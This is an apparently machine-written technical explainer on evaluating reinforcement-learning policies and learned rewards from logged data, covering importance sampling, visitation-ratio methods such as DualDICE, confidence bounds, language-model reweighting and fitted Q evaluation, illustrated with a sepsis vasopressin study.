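# Evaluating learned rewards and policies without online deployment

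## Policies, rewards and logged data: what there is to evaluate

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning for making sequences of decisions, where each choice affects what happens next and which choices come up later. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a reward function gives their consequences a numerical score. Training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. Researchers often learn both from data, the policy from records of past decisions and the reward function from human demonstrations or judgements. Offline evaluation tries to determine how good such a policy or reward function is before any system acts on it.

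In intensive care, patients in septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection, usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors differ on when to add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for that decision from the electronic records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They then evaluated it on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. Under the rule, 87% of these patients would have received vasopressin, compared with the 31% who actually did, and treatment would usually have started sooner. No doctor treated a patient by the rule, so every estimate of how well it works comes from records of what doctors did on their own judgement.

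### States, actions and returns

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In the vasopressin study, each step lasts an hour. The state is the patient's condition as recorded in 14 chart measurements, such as vital signs, laboratory values and organ support. The action is to start vasopressin or not. The transitions depend on the patient's physiology and other care, and nobody knows them exactly. The researchers defined the reward as a weighted sum of death in hospital, blood lactate, mean arterial pressure, an organ failure score, and the dose of norepinephrine.

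The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the patient got there. Whether it holds depends on what the state includes. In *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses the vasopressin study as its worked case, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) object that 14 current readings leave out trends, earlier treatment and the timing of antibiotics. Two patients who need different care can then fall into the same state. This affects evaluation as much as training, because an estimate that relies on the same states leaves out the same information.

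A policy π gives each action a probability in each state. Running it produces a trajectory, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on; here a trajectory is one hospital stay, which the researchers cut off after 120 hours at most. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, where a reward that arrives t steps later counts only γ^t times its face value. At the study's γ of 0.99, a reward one day away keeps about 79% of its weight and a reward five days away about 30%. At 0.90, which the researchers also tried, a reward one day away keeps 8%. The policy value is the expected return:

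J_R(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ]

The expectation is over the starting state, the actions π chooses and the transitions that follow. The subscript should stay because a policy's value is defined only for a particular reward (and environment).

### What a log contains

The behaviour policy is the rule, human or automated, that produced the actions in the log. In the hospital case, it is the combined habits of many doctors. The target policy is the one under assessment. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) means estimating the target policy's value from data that the behaviour policy produced, the problem Jiang and Li (2016) treat in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) lists "logging policy" and "evaluation policy" as synonyms for the behaviour and target policies.

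A log contains at least a sequence of states and actions. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, take as their standard case a set of trajectories that also includes a reward at every step. *Automated Off-Policy Estimator Selection via Supervised Learning* (2024) assumes records that also give the probability of every action available at the time, which automated systems can log. Evaluators need these probabilities to reweight the data towards the target policy. Hospital charts don't record them, so analysts have to estimate the doctors' probabilities from the data. Voloshin and colleagues found that when these estimates are poor, the methods that use them can perform worse than simpler methods that don't. Charts don't record rewards either, and Kalimouttou's team computed them from test results, drug doses and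 deaths. An "action" in a health record may also be an order for a drug rather than its delivery, as Zhao (2026) notes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a review of the field.

A log never contains the outcome of an action that the doctor did not take, so coverage is a constant concern. Coverage is the degree to which the logs include the states that the target policy would reach and the actions it would take. The vasopressin study suggests how small the overlap can be. In 2,362 patients, the rule recommended vasopressin and the doctors gave it at some point, but the two agreed on the hour in only 338 cases, or 14%. This figure does not measure coverage, since other patients in similar states may have received the drug at the hour that the rule prefers. Still, whole courses of treatment that match the rule must be much rarer in the records than the number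 of patients suggests.

### Where a learned reward comes from

Kalimouttou's team wrote their reward by hand, but for many tasks nobody can do that. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) mention in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that even fitting a peg into a hole from camera images usually requires a learned reward. The learned reward R̂ then stands in for the intended reward R, which expresses what the designers or users want.

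Inverse reinforcement learning learns a reward from demonstrations by looking for one that explains the expert's behaviour. In the maximum-entropy version, which Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and the learned reward R̂ is trained to maximise the probability of the demonstrations. The demonstrations do not determine a unique reward, because many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.

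Another source is comparisons, in which people look at two trajectories and say which they prefer, and R̂ has to predict their choices. The usual model is Bradley–Terry, in which the probability that someone prefers trajectory τ₀ to τ₁ is exp(R̂(τ₀)) / [exp(R̂(τ₀)) + exp(R̂(τ₁))], where R̂(τ) is the total learned reward along τ. Under this model, a trajectory whose total reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time, and one whose total is higher by 3 is preferred about 95% of the time. Yu and colleagues caution that people may not judge this way. They review alternatives, including one based on how far each trajectory falls short of optimal decisions.

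Direct labels require more from the annotator, who marks whether a state reaches the goal or draws a curve of the reward accumulated over an episode. A model then learns to reproduce these labels.

### Three quantities that people confuse

Given a policy π, a learned reward R̂ and an intended reward R, the question "how good is it?" can mean at least three things.

| Quantity | Question | What the evaluator needs |
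|---|---|---|
| J_R(π) | How well would this policy serve what people want? | Rewards from R, and either runs of π or logs that cover it |
| J_R̂(π) | How much of the learned reward does this policy collect? | R̂, and either runs of π or logs that cover it |
| Closeness of R̂ to R | Is R̂ a sound thing to optimise, for this policy or another? | Values of both rewards on a common set of transitions, or human judgements in place of R |

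The learned-reward value J_R̂(π) is the easiest to estimate, because R̂ is a program that can be applied to any transition. It is a fair check on training, since a low value means the optimiser has failed to maximise it. But it is weak evidence about J_R(π) unless R̂ is accurate on the transitions that π produces.

The vasopressin reward is hand-written rather than learned, but it also shows how far a reward can diverge from what patients want. Murray and colleagues report that it assigns −20 for a death and +1 for a fall in the norepinephrine dose, and they warn that the small rewards can accumulate hour after hour and outweigh the large penalty. Suppose only those two terms count, γ is 0.99, and a patient's dose falls in each of the first 25 hours before the patient dies in the next. The falls contribute 22.22 and the death subtracts 15.56, which leaves a return of 6.66. A patient who survives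 on a steady dose scores 0. The example is invented and extreme, and the other three components would change the totals, but the form of the reward does not rule it out.

In the study's main comparison, the rule's estimated value under the composite reward was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). The researchers also analysed deaths separately, an outcome closer to what patients care about, and found lower odds of dying when the doctors' action matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81). When they repeated the analysis with equal weights on every component of the reward, the result was no longer statistically significant. Equal weights also make death count for less, as Murray's group points out, so we cannot tell from this check whether the benefit would hold under a reward in which death dominates. Zhao argues that sensitivity to the reward definition should be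 a primary analysis in such work, and that if small changes produce very different policies, the study's finding is a problem with how the reward is specified rather than a better policy. In healthcare, R itself can also be in dispute. For example, Zhao notes that a reward for short hospital stays can favour sending people home too early.

A fitted reward can replace the intended one almost unnoticed. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, a study of herbal prescriptions, estimates the value of its treatment policy with a reward model fitted to data from past patients, and acknowledges that the estimate depends on that model's accuracy. The study computes J_R̂(π), which is meant to approximate J_R(π).

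Policy value is linear in the reward, so J_R(π) − J_R̂(π) is the value of π under the difference R − R̂. If R̂ is never wrong by more than ε on any transition, the two values differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ is 0.99. The error bound has to hold on the transitions that π visits. A low error on a test set does not guarantee this, because optimising R̂ moves the policy away from the data used to check R̂, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues point out in *STARC* (2023). Raw numerical error can also overstate how much two rewards differ. For example, 10R is numerically far from R but ranks all policies in the same order.

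Measuring how close a learned reward is to R requires R or a substitute. Benchmarks usually include R. When it is unavailable, Gleave and colleagues suggest training a proxy on a large body of human data, or comparing several learned rewards on the assumption that a large cluster is more likely to be correct. Clustering seems weaker, because methods that share a bias in their data can agree and all be wrong.

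### Regret

Regret is the return lost, under the intended reward R, by following one policy instead of a better one. The regret of following π instead of π′ is J_R(π′) − J_R(π), where π′ is usually an optimal policy for R. For a learned reward R̂, the relevant regret is the return lost by optimising R̂ instead of R. If π_R is optimal under R and π_R̂ is optimal under R̂, this regret is J_R(π_R) − J_R(π_R̂). A useful distance between rewards should be small only when this regret is small.

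In the hospital case, the 31 points would be the doctors' regret relative to the rule if the composite reward were the intended one and the estimate were accurate. The rule's own regret is unknown, because nobody knows the best possible policy. Regret also depends on the environment. If vasopressin had no effect on any of the five components, every rule for starting it would have zero regret, even with badly chosen weights.

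### When nobody may run the policy

The direct way to learn J_R(π) is to run π many times and average the returns. Voloshin and colleagues do this in their simulated benchmarks, using 10,000 runs of the target policy to get a true value for scoring the estimators. Jiang and Li write that running the policy outside a simulation may be "expensive, risky, or unethical/illegal". An untested driving policy can kill someone, and gathering experience with a robot or a tutoring program is slow and expensive. Where live tests are possible, as with recommender systems, firms still use logs to assess candidate policies beforehand. Testing a learned reward also requires training a policy on it first, and a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward.

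*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses "offline" strictly to mean that the dataset is collected once and the learner has no further contact with the environment. Evaluators often use more than a fixed dataset, such as a simulator or new human labels. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares treatment policies on a neural-network simulator of each test patient, and tests whether a policy trained on that patient's own data beats one trained on similar patients or on everybody. Evaluators can run a simulator as often as they like, but the returns are only as accurate as its transitions. They can also collect new labels by asking people to compare stored trajectories. These labels provide information about R but not about how a patient would respond to a new treatment, so the evaluator still needs logs, a simulator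 or a trial to learn that.

Kalimouttou's team themselves call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. Murray and colleagues also urge caution, because pooled trials of vasopressin and related drugs found a relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04), a much weaker effect than the offline analysis suggests. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the offline analysis reports an odds ratio rather than a relative risk, and the pooled estimate concerns whether to give such drugs, while the learned rule concerns when to give them.

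## Estimating a policy's value by reweighting the logs

Importance sampling estimates a target policy's expected return as a weighted average of the logged returns. The weight is above 1 for trajectories that the target policy would produce more often than the behaviour policy, and below 1 for those it would produce less often. Computing the weights requires the probability that each policy gives to each logged action, but no model of how the environment responds.

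### Why the weights give the right answer

Write π_b for the behaviour policy and π for the target. The probability that π produces a trajectory τ is a product of the starting probability, the action probabilities and the transition probabilities:

p_π(τ) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The formula for π_b is the same except for the action probabilities. When we divide one by the other, the starting and transition probabilities cancel, which leaves the weight

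W(τ) = p_π(τ) / p_π_b(τ) = [π(a₀ | s₀) / π_b(a₀ | s₀)] × [π(a₁ | s₁) / π_b(a₁ | s₁)] × …

This cancellation is why the method works in a hospital, where nobody knows the transition probabilities. Now let G(τ) be the return of a trajectory. The expected value of W × G over logs from the behaviour policy is

Σ p_π_b(τ) × [p_π(τ) / p_π_b(τ)] × G(τ) = Σ p_π(τ) × G(τ) = J_R(π),

where the sums run over all trajectories. The average of W × G over the logs is therefore an unbiased estimate of the target policy's value.

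The derivation requires the behaviour policy to have some chance of taking any action the target policy might take, because otherwise the first sum leaves out some of the target's trajectories. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that this standard condition usually rules out logs from a deterministic behaviour policy. Jiang and Li add that the target policy must not depend on the logs used to evaluate it. If an analyst picks the policy that scores best on a set of logs, its score on those logs will tend to be too high.

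### Ten decisions and twenty decisions

An unbiased estimator is correct on average over many possible datasets, but its estimate from any one of them can be far off. Suppose there are two actions at every step, the behaviour policy picks each with probability 1/2, and the target policy always picks the first. Each matching step multiplies the weight by 2, and a single mismatch sets it to 0. With ten decisions, a trajectory that matches throughout has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The behaviour policy produces one such trajectory in 1,024, so 10,000 logged trajectories include about 10 of them, and all the others have a weight of 0.

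If every matching trajectory has a return of 1, the true value is 1. Each match adds about 0.1 to the estimate, so 7 matches give 0.72 and 13 give 1.33. The variance of a single weighted return is 1,023, so the standard error of the average is √(1,023 / 10,000), or about 0.32.

With twenty decisions, the weight of a match is 1,048,576, and there is a 99% chance that 10,000 logs contain no match, which makes the estimate 0. Nearly all the other datasets contain exactly one match, which makes the estimate 105. These outcomes still average to 1, as unbiasedness requires. The true standard error is about 10.2, but an analyst who calculates it from logs without a match will get 0, because every weighted return is 0. Bringing the standard error back to 0.32 would take about 10 million logs.

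Effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of trajectories:

n_eff = (Σ Wᵢ)² / Σ Wᵢ²

If all the weights are equal, n_eff is the number of logs. In the ten-step example, it is the number of matches, about 10 out of 10,000. Those matching logs have the same distribution as runs of the target policy, so the evaluator learns about as much from them as from ten live runs. In advance, we can approximate n_eff by dividing the number of logs by the expected squared weight. This gives 10,000 / 1,024, or about 10, for ten steps and about 0.01 for twenty.

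n_eff can be high even when the estimate is poor, because the formula uses only the weights that appear in the logs. Suppose the behaviour policy takes action B once in 10,000 decisions, the target policy takes it half the time, and each trajectory is a single decision. A sample of 1,000 logged trajectories will probably contain no B. Every weight is then about 0.5 and n_eff is 1,000, even though the logs contain no data on an action the target policy takes half the time. The average weight is a useful second check, since its expected value is 1 and here it is about 0.5.

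### Four versions of the estimator

Evaluators can reduce the variance by dropping unnecessary ratios or by rescaling the weights. In the formulas below, n is the number of logged trajectories, rᵢₜ is the reward of trajectory i at step t, and wᵢₜ is the product of that trajectory's ratios through step t. Wᵢ and Gᵢ are the full weight and return of trajectory i.

| Version | Estimate | Bias | Variance |
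|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-wise | (1/n) Σᵢ Wᵢ Gᵢ | None | Very high over long horizons |
| Per-decision | (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ wᵢₜ rᵢₜ | None | Usually lower, with exceptions |
| Weighted trajectory-wise | Σᵢ Wᵢ Gᵢ / Σᵢ Wᵢ | Some, shrinking as n grows | Usually much lower than without rescaling |
| Weighted per-decision | Σₜ γᵗ (Σᵢ wᵢₜ rᵢₜ / Σᵢ wᵢₜ) | Some, shrinking as n grows | Often the lowest of the four |

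Precup, Sutton and Singh introduced the per-decision version in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*. A reward at step t cannot depend on later actions, so the ratios from later steps only add noise. The per-decision version leaves them out, which introduces no bias because each ratio has an expected value of 1. In any state, Σ π_b(a | s) × π(a | s) / π_b(a | s) = Σ π(a | s) = 1, summing over actions.

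Suppose the return of 1 in the ten-step example arrives as 0.1 per step, without discounting. In the per-decision estimate, a log that matches for six steps and then deviates contributes its first six rewards, and the standard error drops from 0.32 to 0.077. With twenty steps of 0.05 each, it drops from 10.2 to 1.25, which is still too large to be useful when the true value is 1. If the whole reward comes at the end, as it does when the outcome is survival, the per-decision and trajectory-wise estimates are identical.

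The per-decision version can have higher variance than the trajectory-wise one, as Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) show in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, though researchers have often assumed otherwise. Suppose every trajectory earns 1 at the first step and loses 1 at the second. The return is always 0, so the trajectory-wise estimate is always exact. The per-decision version can give the two rewards different weights, so they may not cancel, and with the policies from our example a single log yields 0, 2 or −2. In one of their own two-step examples, the variance is 0.12 for the trajectory-wise version and 0.24 for the per-decision one. They also prove that the per-decision variance cannot be higher when large weights tend to go with large weighted rewards, which they expect when the target policy is close to optimal.

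The weighted, or self-normalised, versions divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of logs. In the ten-step example, the weighted estimate is exactly 1 whether there are 7 matches or 13, because chance variation in the number of matches cancels. If the matching returns are 0 or 1 with equal probability, the standard error is about 0.16, compared with 0.23 for the plain version. This division also removes the estimator's sensitivity to the zero point of the reward. If we add 100 to every return, the plain estimator's standard error rises from 0.32 to about 32, while the weighted estimate just moves up by 100.

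*Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) points out that a weighted estimate cannot exceed the largest possible return. The plain estimator has no such limit, so it can produce 105 even when no trajectory earns more than 1.

The weighted estimate is biased. If there is only one log and its weight is positive, the weight cancels and the estimate is just that log's return, which reflects the behaviour policy. Thomas and Brunskill show that, for a related estimator, the expected value moves from the behaviour policy's value towards the target's as logs accumulate. With few logs, a weighted estimate can therefore be too close to the behaviour policy's value. Thomas and Brunskill argue that this bias is often worth accepting, because mean squared error is the variance plus the squared bias, and allowing a small bias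 can greatly reduce the variance. Jiang and Li report that practitioners regard the weighted per-decision version as the most practical of the family. However, if no log matches the target policy's choices over twenty decisions, the weighted returns and the weights both sum to 0, so the weighted estimate is undefined.

### Weighting visits instead of whole trajectories

All four versions multiply ratios over the whole past, although under the Markov assumption the past matters only through the current state. Marginalised estimators therefore weight each logged reward by how often its state and action would occur under the target policy, relative to how often they occur in the logs.

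The discounted visitation distribution of a policy is

d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a under π),

and the policy value is an average over logged state-action pairs, drawn from the behaviour policy's distribution d_b:

J_R(π) = [1 / (1 − γ)] × E[ (d_π(s, a) / d_b(s, a)) × r ].

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a practical estimator of this kind for long and unending tasks. The "curse of horizon" is the exponential growth in variance that comes from multiplying ratios. The paper illustrates the remedy with states arranged in a ring, where the two policies prefer to move in opposite directions. Suppose the behaviour policy moves clockwise 80% of the time and the target policy 20%. Both visit every state equally often in the long run, so the weight is just the ratio for the current action, which is either 1/4 or 4. The expected squared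 weight is 3.25 however long the trajectory, whereas the expected square of the product of ratios reaches about 131,000 after ten steps.

The gain can be just as large in our two-action example. Suppose the actions don't affect later states, and the first action always gives a reward of 0.1. At each step, the weight is 2 for the first action and 0 for the second, whatever happened before. With ten steps and 10,000 logs, the standard error is 0.003, compared with 0.077 for the per-decision version. But if the only reward is for choosing the first action all ten times, the state must include whether the trajectory has matched so far. The weight at the last step is then 1,024 again, and the standard error is no lower than in the per-decision version.

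Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, show that this difference is not peculiar to particular estimators. They derive the lowest error that any well-behaved estimator can achieve with large samples. If C bounds the ratio for a single action, C′ bounds the visitation ratio, R_max bounds the reward and there are T + 1 steps, the bounds on the variance (before dividing by the number of logs) are

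- with the Markov assumption, at most C′ × R_max² × (T + 1)²
- without it, at most C^(T+1) × R_max² × (T + 1)².

They also show that, under mild conditions, exponential growth in the second case is unavoidable. The first bound depends on C′, which can be enormous, as the 1,024 above illustrates. Their method, double reinforcement learning, is a form of doubly robust estimation that combines estimated visitation ratios with a fitted value function. It attains the lower limit if both components become accurate fast enough.

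Even exact visitation ratios do not guarantee lower variance over short horizons. In another two-step example from Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, the variance is 0.23 for the trajectory-wise version, 0.27 for the per-decision version and 0.32 for the marginalised one. The marginalised version's advantage appears over long horizons. They prove that the trajectory-wise variance grows exponentially with the horizon, while the marginalised variance in some cases grows only with the square of the horizon.

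### How to estimate the visitation ratio

The logs contain no visits by the target policy, so nobody can calculate the ratio by counting. Liu, Tang and colleagues start from a balance condition. The discounted visits to a state must equal the trajectories that start there plus the discounted arrivals from other states:

d_π(s′) = (1 − γ) × p(s₀ = s′) + γ × Σ d_π(s) × π(a | s) × T(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over all s and a. If w(s) is the ratio of state visits under the two policies, we can replace d_π(s) by w(s) × d_b(s) and estimate both sides from logged transitions. Only the correct w satisfies the condition in every state.

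Checking each state separately would require many logged arrivals at the same state, which are rare when states are continuous. The researchers instead multiply the imbalance by a test function f(s′) and average it over the logs. They search simultaneously for the f that maximises the average imbalance and the w that minimises this maximum. If the set of test functions contains the target policy's true value function, this maximum imbalance limits the error in the estimated policy value. The method requires a known behaviour policy that visits every state.

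The method was tested on a pendulum, a traffic-light simulator and a taxi simulation with 2,000 states. In the taxi task it was almost as accurate as running the target policy, and its error shrank with longer trajectories, while the error of ordinary importance sampling grew. However, the task was favourable because the target and behaviour policies' actions probably overlapped a great deal. The target was a policy after 1,000 iterations of training, and the behaviour policy mixed it with a version from iteration 950.

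*DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) removed the need to know the behaviour policy. The method takes transitions (s, a, r, s′), which may come from several unknown policies, and a sample of starting states. It uses the fact that, for positive m, ½mx² − nx is smallest at x = n/m. If m is the frequency of a state-action pair in the data and n is its frequency under the target policy, this x is the ratio we want. But when summed over all state-action pairs, the second term is an average over the target policy's visits, which the data do not contain.

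To get around this, they write x as the difference between a function ν at one step and its expected discounted value at the next: x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γ × E[ν(s′, a′)], where the target policy chooses a′. Summed along the target policy's trajectories, the intermediate terms cancel and only the starting states remain. The problem becomes

minimise ½ × E_data[ (ν(s, a) − γ × E[ν(s′, a′)])² ] − (1 − γ) × E_start[ ν(s₀, a₀) ],

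and every quantity in it can be estimated from the data and the target policy. At the minimum, the expression inside the square equals the visitation ratio. We can check this with a single state, two equally common logged actions and a target that always picks the first. If x₁ and x₂ are the values of that expression for the two actions, the objective is ¼x₁² + ¼x₂² − x₁, which is smallest at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, the correct ratios.

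The squared term contains an expectation over the next state, so estimating the term from a single logged transition gives a biased result. DualDICE therefore trains a second function to represent the ratio while it optimises ν. Its guarantee requires the data to include every state-action pair the target policy would visit, and the ratio to be bounded. The error then comes from the limited flexibility of the two functions, imperfect optimisation and the finite sample. In the taxi simulation, DualDICE performed about as well as an earlier ratio estimator. It was clearly better on two control tasks with neural networks, a balancing pole and a reaching arm, and the earlier method was too unstable to give a usable estimate for the arm. All three tasks were simulated, and the researchers left tests on real data to future work.

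### Unknown behaviour probabilities

When logs don't record action probabilities, as with hospital charts, analysts usually estimate them by fitting a model that predicts the logged action from the state. The model's errors multiply across steps, so if it underestimates the probability of every logged action by 10%, the weight is too high by a factor of 2.9 after ten steps and 8.2 after twenty. A weighted estimator cancels an error that is the same for every trajectory, but not one that varies between trajectories.

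Kallus and Uehara find that, with large samples, the lowest achievable error is the same whether or not the evaluator knows the probabilities π_b, because the target policy's value depends only on the environment and the target policy. This result applies only to the best possible estimator.

DualDICE avoids modelling π_b, but neither approach accounts for information that the behaviour policy used but the log omits. A doctor may start vasopressin early because a patient looks worse than the chart suggests. Patients who receive the drug early then tend to be sicker than patients with the same recorded state who do not, and the estimate mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of being sicker. To interpret an estimate as the effect of adopting the policy, we have to assume that the recorded state captures every reason for an action that also affects the outcome.

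### Deterministic target policies

Many learned policies always choose the action with the highest estimated value. With a small set of actions, importance sampling still applies, but a log's weight drops to 0 the first time its action differs from the policy's. Suppose a treatment rule picks one action each hour, and doctors choose that action 95% of the time, independently from hour to hour. Over 120 hours, the cut-off in the vasopressin study, doctors would match the rule every hour in only about 0.2% of stays, or about 22 of the study's 10,217 evaluation patients. Each of those patients would have a weight of about 470.

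Reweighting is harder with continuous actions, such as a drug dose or a steering angle, because a logged action almost never equals the target policy's action exactly. Evaluators can count nearby actions as matches or evaluate a slightly randomised version of the target. Both introduce bias because the estimate then describes a somewhat different policy. Allowing smaller differences from the target's action reduces that bias but leaves fewer usable logs. The DualDICE objective needs only the target's chosen actions, so evaluators can compute it for a deterministic policy. But its guarantee requires a bounded ratio, which does not exist in this case, and the estimate depends on how the fitted functions generalise between similar actions.

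### Confidence bounds

Someone deciding whether to deploy a policy often needs a high-confidence lower bound on its value rather than a best guess. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows how to compute such a bound from importance-weighted returns. A 95% bound exceeds the true value in at most 5% of datasets. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by the same three researchers, extends this idea to training. The user chooses a minimum performance and a confidence level, which limits the probability that the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum.

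Such guarantees require many logs when the weights are large. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Jiang and Li discuss, the average of n independent values with range b is within b × √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of its expected value with probability at least 1 − δ. In the ten-step example, b is 1,024, so 10,000 logs give a 95% interval of ±13.9 around the estimate, while the true value is 1. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 would take about 193 million logs. The 2015 method replaces Hoeffding's inequality with one designed for importance-weighted returns, but *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) still judges that it needs too much data for fields such as robotics, where data are scarce.

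Analysts usually compromise by using an approximate interval. They can assume that the average is normally distributed, which gives about ±0.63 in the ten-step example, or use the bootstrap, which resamples the logs with replacement and recalculates the estimate each time. These intervals are much narrower than exact bounds, but they can fail when the data are sparse. With twenty decisions and no matching log, every bootstrap sample gives an estimate of 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 even though the true value is 1. An exact bound would include the true value here, but it would be too wide to be informative. Both kinds of interval measure only sampling error, so they do not account for wrong behaviour probabilities or omitted variables.

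### Recent work and language models

Visitation-ratio methods are still used as baselines. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) compares against DualDICE on MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and reports that some of the estimated ratios were negative. True visitation ratios cannot be negative, so these values are estimation errors, and the original DualDICE objective does not prevent them. The paper also divides by the sum of the estimated ratios, as in weighted importance sampling.

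For a language model, each token of a response is an action, and the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. Two different token sequences never lead to the same state, so a marginalised estimator has no shared states to use. Kallus and Uehara prove more generally that when the state is the whole history, the visitation ratio equals the product of the action ratios. Treating the whole response as one action doesn't help either, because the ratio of the response's probabilities under the two policies is that same product.

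Small differences between models therefore compound over a response. Suppose the expected squared ratio for each token is 1.02, whatever came before it, so the models nearly agree at each step. Over 500 tokens, the expected squared weight is about 20,000, and 10,000 logged responses have an effective sample size of about 0.5. If the expected squared ratio is 1.001 instead, the effective sample size is about 6,100. Reweighting can thus compare a model with a slightly adjusted version of itself, or evaluate short outputs, but it is nearly useless for long responses from substantially different models.

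Language model logs have one advantage over hospital records because the operator can record the exact probability of every token. These must be the probabilities used for sampling. Many systems exclude unlikely tokens before they sample, and the estimate is biased if the target model might produce an excluded token. An evaluator can also generate new responses from the target model without showing them to anyone, so for single responses the logs are mainly valuable for the user reactions they contain.

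Reinforcement learning for language models also commonly uses ratios of token probabilities, to correct for responses written by a slightly older version of the model. Proximal policy optimisation, a widely used training algorithm, limits the effect of each token's ratio once it moves outside a narrow range around 1. Some newer variants use the geometric mean of the ratios over the response, which would turn the weight of 1,024 in the ten-step example into 2. Both methods keep training stable by accepting bias, so averaging returns with these weights no longer gives an unbiased estimate of J_R(π).

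## Estimating a policy's value with a fitted model, and doubly robust estimators

Importance sampling ignores what happens in a log after the logged actions depart from the target policy's, but a fitted model can still learn from those data. The evaluator estimates from the logs how good each action is in each state, or how the environment responds to it, and then calculates the target policy's value. This estimate usually varies much less across datasets than a reweighted one. But it is biased if the model is wrong, and the evaluator can rarely tell from the logs by how much. Doubly robust estimators start from a model's estimate and correct it with reweighted outcomes.

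### Fitted Q evaluation

The Q-function of a policy, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The policy value is its average over starting states:

J_R(π) = E[ Q(s₀, a₀) ], where π chooses a₀.

The return from any step is the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next step, so Q satisfies the Bellman equation

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ × Q(s′, a′) ], where π chooses a′.

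Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, turned this equation into a series of ordinary regressions, which they called fitted Q evaluation (FQE). They were training driving policies from logs and needed to check, without running a policy, whether it would stay in its lane and drive smoothly. FQE takes logged transitions (s, a, r, s′) and an arbitrary first guess Q̂₀. Round k has two steps:

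1. For every transition, compute the regression target y = r + γ × Q̂ₖ₋₁(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the target policy would choose in s′.
2. Fit a new function Q̂ₖ that predicts y from s and a.

After the last round, the evaluator averages Q̂ over the starting states, using the target policy's first actions. This calculation does not use the behaviour policy's probabilities. If the regressions were exact, each round would multiply the largest error in Q̂ by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 it would take about 460 rounds to remove 99% of the initial error.

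When tasks have a fixed number of steps, evaluators can work backwards from the end. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (2021) sets the value after the last step to 0, and each regression then estimates the value one step earlier. *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) describes a further change for neural networks, in which a separate copy of the network supplies the targets and is updated only at intervals.

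In the ten-step example, the behaviour policy picks each of two actions half the time, the target policy always picks the first, and the first action always pays 0.1. Nothing else changes between steps, so there is only one state. The first regression gives the actions values of 0.1 and 0. In the second, either action leads to a step where the target policy will earn another 0.1, so the values are 0.2 and 0.1. After ten regressions the first action has a value of 1, which is correct. The regressions use every logged step, including those after a mismatch. The per-decision estimator gives those steps zero weight, and it had a standard error of 0.077 with 10,000 logs. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) uses a similar one-state problem to argue that the exponential variance of importance sampling comes from ignoring states, since every action sequence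 passes through the same one.

As with marginalised estimators, this advantage disappears if the only reward is for picking the first action every time. With twenty decisions, 10,000 logs will probably contain no complete match, so the regression has no data on the final reward and its estimate of it is a guess.

### How a fitted Q-function becomes biased

One source of bias is misspecification, which means that none of the functions the regression can choose from matches the true one. For example, a straight line cannot fit a Q-function that rises and then falls, however many logs there are. Jiang and Li consider this the main weakness of regression estimates, because we generally cannot measure from the data how far the best available function is from the true one.

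FQE can fail even if the available functions include the true Q. Suppose there are two states and one action, both states lead to state 2, and every reward is 0, so the true values are 0. The regression can only fit values of the form w in state 1 and 2w in state 2, which match the true values when w = 0. If w starts at 1 and γ is 0.99, the regression target in both states is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. If the states are equally common in the logs, the least-squares fit is w = (1.98 + 2 × 1.98) / 5 = 1.188. Each round increases w by 18.8%, so after 50 rounds w is about 5,500.

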